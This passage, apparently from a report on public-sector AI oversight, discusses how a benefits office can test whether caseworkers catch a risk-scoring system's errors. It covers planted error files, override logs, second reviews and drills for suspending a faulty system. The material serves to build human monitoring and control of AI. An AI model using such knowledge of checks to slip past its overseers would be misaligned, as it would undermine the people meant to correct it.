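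A planted error could also reach a customer. A fake claim might set off a payment, a letter or a fraud investigation. The office should use invented claimants with reserved reference numbers that the payment system rejects, and never alter a real person's file. At the end of each day, somebody should check that every planted file has come back. Where approval leads to immediate action, for instance when an AI agent sends an email as soon as a person clicks "approve", the test should run in a separate copy of the system. This protects customers, though staff may then realise that it's a test.

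Staff may reasonably see the test as surveillance. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected images, and a manager at the benefits office might be tempted to do the same after ten files. The office could agree with staff representatives that managers see only team results, while each caseworker sees her own and can discuss them with a trainer. A later manager could abandon that agreement, so it is safer to delete individual results once the caseworker has had her feedback. The office then could not follow one person's progress over several years.

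Finally, the AI system may change before the office has collected enough results. A score that needs a year of planted files could describe how well a caseworker oversaw a version that is no longer used. The office can keep a small set of files to compare results over time, replace the rest regularly and run a short team test after each update. It can also require the supplier to announce changes. None of this helps with a kind of error that nobody expects, so the office also needs to look at real decisions.

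### Override logs, second reviews and drills

The easiest evidence to collect is a log of how often staff override the system, which many offices could produce today. But the override rate is weak evidence of judgement. In the example of 1,000 claims with five wrong scores, the careful caseworker overrides about 103 scores if she acts on every suspicion. A colleague who overrode 103 scores at random would have the same rate but catch, on average, only 0.5 of the five wrong scores.

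A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. Logs are more useful for noticing changes. If overrides drop by half in the month that caseloads double, the office has a reason to investigate. A log that also records the time spent on each claim can show who accepted a score within seconds.

In a second review, an experienced colleague checks a sample of real decisions. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist who uses record-keeping software to audit diagnoses that colleagues made with an AI tool. The second reviewer should reach her own decision before she sees the score or the first reviewer's decision.

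A second review has the advantage of using real errors, but these are rare. If five scores in 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 200 claims will contain about one wrong score. The office would need a much larger sample to estimate what share of errors staff catch. Suppose second reviewers check 4,000 claims and find 12 wrong scores, nine of which caseworkers had already caught. That suggests caseworkers catch 75% of errors. The estimate will be too high if both groups miss the same difficult errors, and it's very imprecise with only 12 errors.

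Those 4,000 reviews would also take 1,000 hours, twice as long as the team test with planted files. The office would do better to review a few hundred claims to find out what kinds of error occur. It could then plant errors of those kinds in its next test.

Neither method shows whether the office could stop a faulty system. That is usually other people's job, and a caseworker who spots every merged record can't do much if nobody answers her report. Offices can practise stopping a system with a drill, as pilots and reactor operators do for emergencies.

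In a simple drill, an organiser announces that the risk score has started merging records, then times how long it takes to reach somebody with the authority to suspend the score, to suspend it in a test copy and to tell caseworkers how to carry on without it. The drill takes a few people a morning, and it may reveal that only one person can switch off the score and that this person is on holiday. If the office has 1,000 caseworkers each handling four claims an hour, and the fault affects one claim in 50, every hour of delay means another 80 wrong scores.

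An announced drill doesn't test whether staff would notice a problem without being warned. Once the announced drill runs smoothly, the organiser could plant a cluster of merged records in one team's queue without warning and measure how long the first report takes to reach the technicians.
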